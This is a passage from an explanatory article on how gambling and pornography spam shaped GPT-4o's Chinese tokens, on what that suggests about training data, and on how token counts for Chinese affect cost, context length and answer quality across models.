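| GPT-4o | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 0.17% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

Gambling accounts for 459 of GPT-4o's polluted tokens and pornography for 219, and together they make up about 41% of its long Chinese tokens. The abstract of the conference version of *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* gives 23%, but the table in that version has the same numbers as the table above. GPT-4 may have no polluted tokens only because its token list has very few long Chinese tokens.

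Spam can get into a collection even through legitimate pages. In mC4, a public collection of web text, the researchers found a Chinese news site with ordinary articles in the middle of the page and gambling advertisements at the top and bottom. The name of one lottery game appeared 67 times. A filter that accepts or rejects whole pages can't remove the advertisements without also removing the news.

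### From tokens to training text

The same paper tries to work out how much spam OpenAI's Chinese text contains. Because the method adds frequent tokens first, a token's position in the list gives a rough idea of how often it appeared in the sample. The researchers fitted this relationship on public collections:

frequency ≈ a × position^b

The formula was tested on mC4, where the spam could be counted directly. It estimated that 3.1% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.1%.

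The researchers also estimated that pages related to a Japanese adult-film actress, whose name is a token in GPT-4o's list, made up about 0.5% of the training text. When they mixed such pages into a public collection at that rate and built a new token list, her name landed at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's list. But the paper sometimes describes the 0.5% as a share of all the training text and sometimes as a share of the Chinese part, which could be very different amounts.

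The paper also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello", but this figure is easy to misread. The two tokens are almost side by side in the list, so by the formula they should be about equally common. The difference seems to come mainly from length, because the calculation weights each token by its size, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two.

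The token list is also an imperfect guide to what the model learned, because OpenAI could have built the list from a raw sample and removed the spam before training the model. The models' behaviour fits this possibility, since a model learns little about a token that rarely appears in its training text. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of ordinary long Chinese tokens but only 44% of the polluted ones. When asked to repeat the tokens, it succeeded with 96% of the ordinary ones and 54% of the polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, which uses the older list, repeated all of them.

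The researchers think it more likely that the model saw the spam in its main training but not in the later stages that taught it to answer questions. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that GPT-5 learned from adult websites. It relies on the size of the numbers that represent each token in gpt-oss, since these should stay small for tokens that never appeared in training. A reader objected that many other things affect those numbers. The token list is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's sample contained a lot of Chinese spam, but weaker evidence that the spam affected the models.

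The 773 tokens probably do limited damage to how the models handle ordinary Chinese. They make up only about 0.4% of a list of some 200,000, and few users will type them. The greater loss may be the useful phrases that could have been on the list instead. In July 2026, Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* found that the GPT-5 series still used the same list.

### What Chinese costs in tokens

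The token list also affects what users pay, because most companies charge by the token. If Chinese was rare in the sample, the list has few Chinese phrases, so a Chinese text breaks into more tokens and costs more. The extra tokens also slow down answers and take up more of the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once.

Chinese used to cost about twice as much as English to process, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI Fees Up to 15x Cheaper for English Than Other Languages*. The difference has since shrunk. Mason AI Lab, a little-known website, found that Chinese took 1.6 to 2.5 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's token list, and 1.1 to 1.6 times as many with the newer list, typically 1.34. In June, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported nearly the same range for Claude and GPT models, 11% to 64% more tokens. CGTN also reported that Chinese takes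 fewer tokens than English on Qwen and DeepSeek, while Mason AI Lab found the two languages about equal on those models.

At a ratio of 1.34 Chinese tokens to each English token, a report that takes 100,000 tokens in English takes 134,000 in Chinese and costs about a third more to process. A 200,000-token context window holds only as much Chinese text as would take about 149,000 tokens in English.

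That is mild compared with many languages. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026) reports on a September study of 200 languages, which found that token counts differed by up to 17 times within a single model. Even among the 20 languages most common online, the one needing the most tokens took 1.5 to 5 times as many as the one needing the fewest, depending on the model.

The ratio of Chinese to English token counts can mislead when the English count also changes. Anthropic introduced a new token list with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the same text can take up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. If the English and Chinese counts both rise by a third, the ratio stays the same, but the Chinese user pays more at the same price per token. Prices per token differ even more between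 models. CGTN lists $2.50 per million input tokens for Qwen3.7-Max and $0.28 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so the choice of model can affect the bill far more than the choice of language.

Wizwand's *Tokenizer Compression on C4 (zh subset)* (2026) measures Chinese web text alone, apparently in characters per token. If so, 1,000 characters take about 650 tokens with DeepSeek-R1, 680 with gpt-oss, 690 with Qwen 3 and 775 with Llama 3. DeepSeek's and Llama's token lists are the same size, about 128,000 tokens, so DeepSeek probably does better because its list was built from a sample with more Chinese. But gpt-oss, an American model, does slightly better than the Chinese model Qwen 3, helped by a longer list, so American models aren't necessarily inefficient in Chinese.

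More Chinese in the sample wouldn't remove every difference between languages. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 token lists for 97 languages, each built from text in a single language. Even with equal amounts of text and lists of equal length, some languages needed many more tokens than others to express the same content.

### Do more tokens mean worse answers?

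*The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues) tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that the more tokens a language needed per word, the lower the models scored. The cause is uncertain, because languages that need many tokens per word usually also have little training text. In Chinese, Lyu and colleagues suspected that the extra tokens in Traditional script affected which names models chose in SC-TC-Bench, but they didn't test this.

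Fewer tokens aren't always better either. When GPT-4o reads a common four-character phrase as one token, it needs to have learned which characters the token contains. GPT-4-turbo, which splits the same phrases into smaller pieces, repeated every ordinary phrase in the pollution study correctly, while GPT-4o missed 4% and the smaller o3-mini missed 10%. Anthropic likewise presented the new list in Claude Opus 4.7 as an improvement in how the model processes text, although it uses more tokens. One wrong character in a name can mean a different person, so a few extra tokens may be worthwhile for names.
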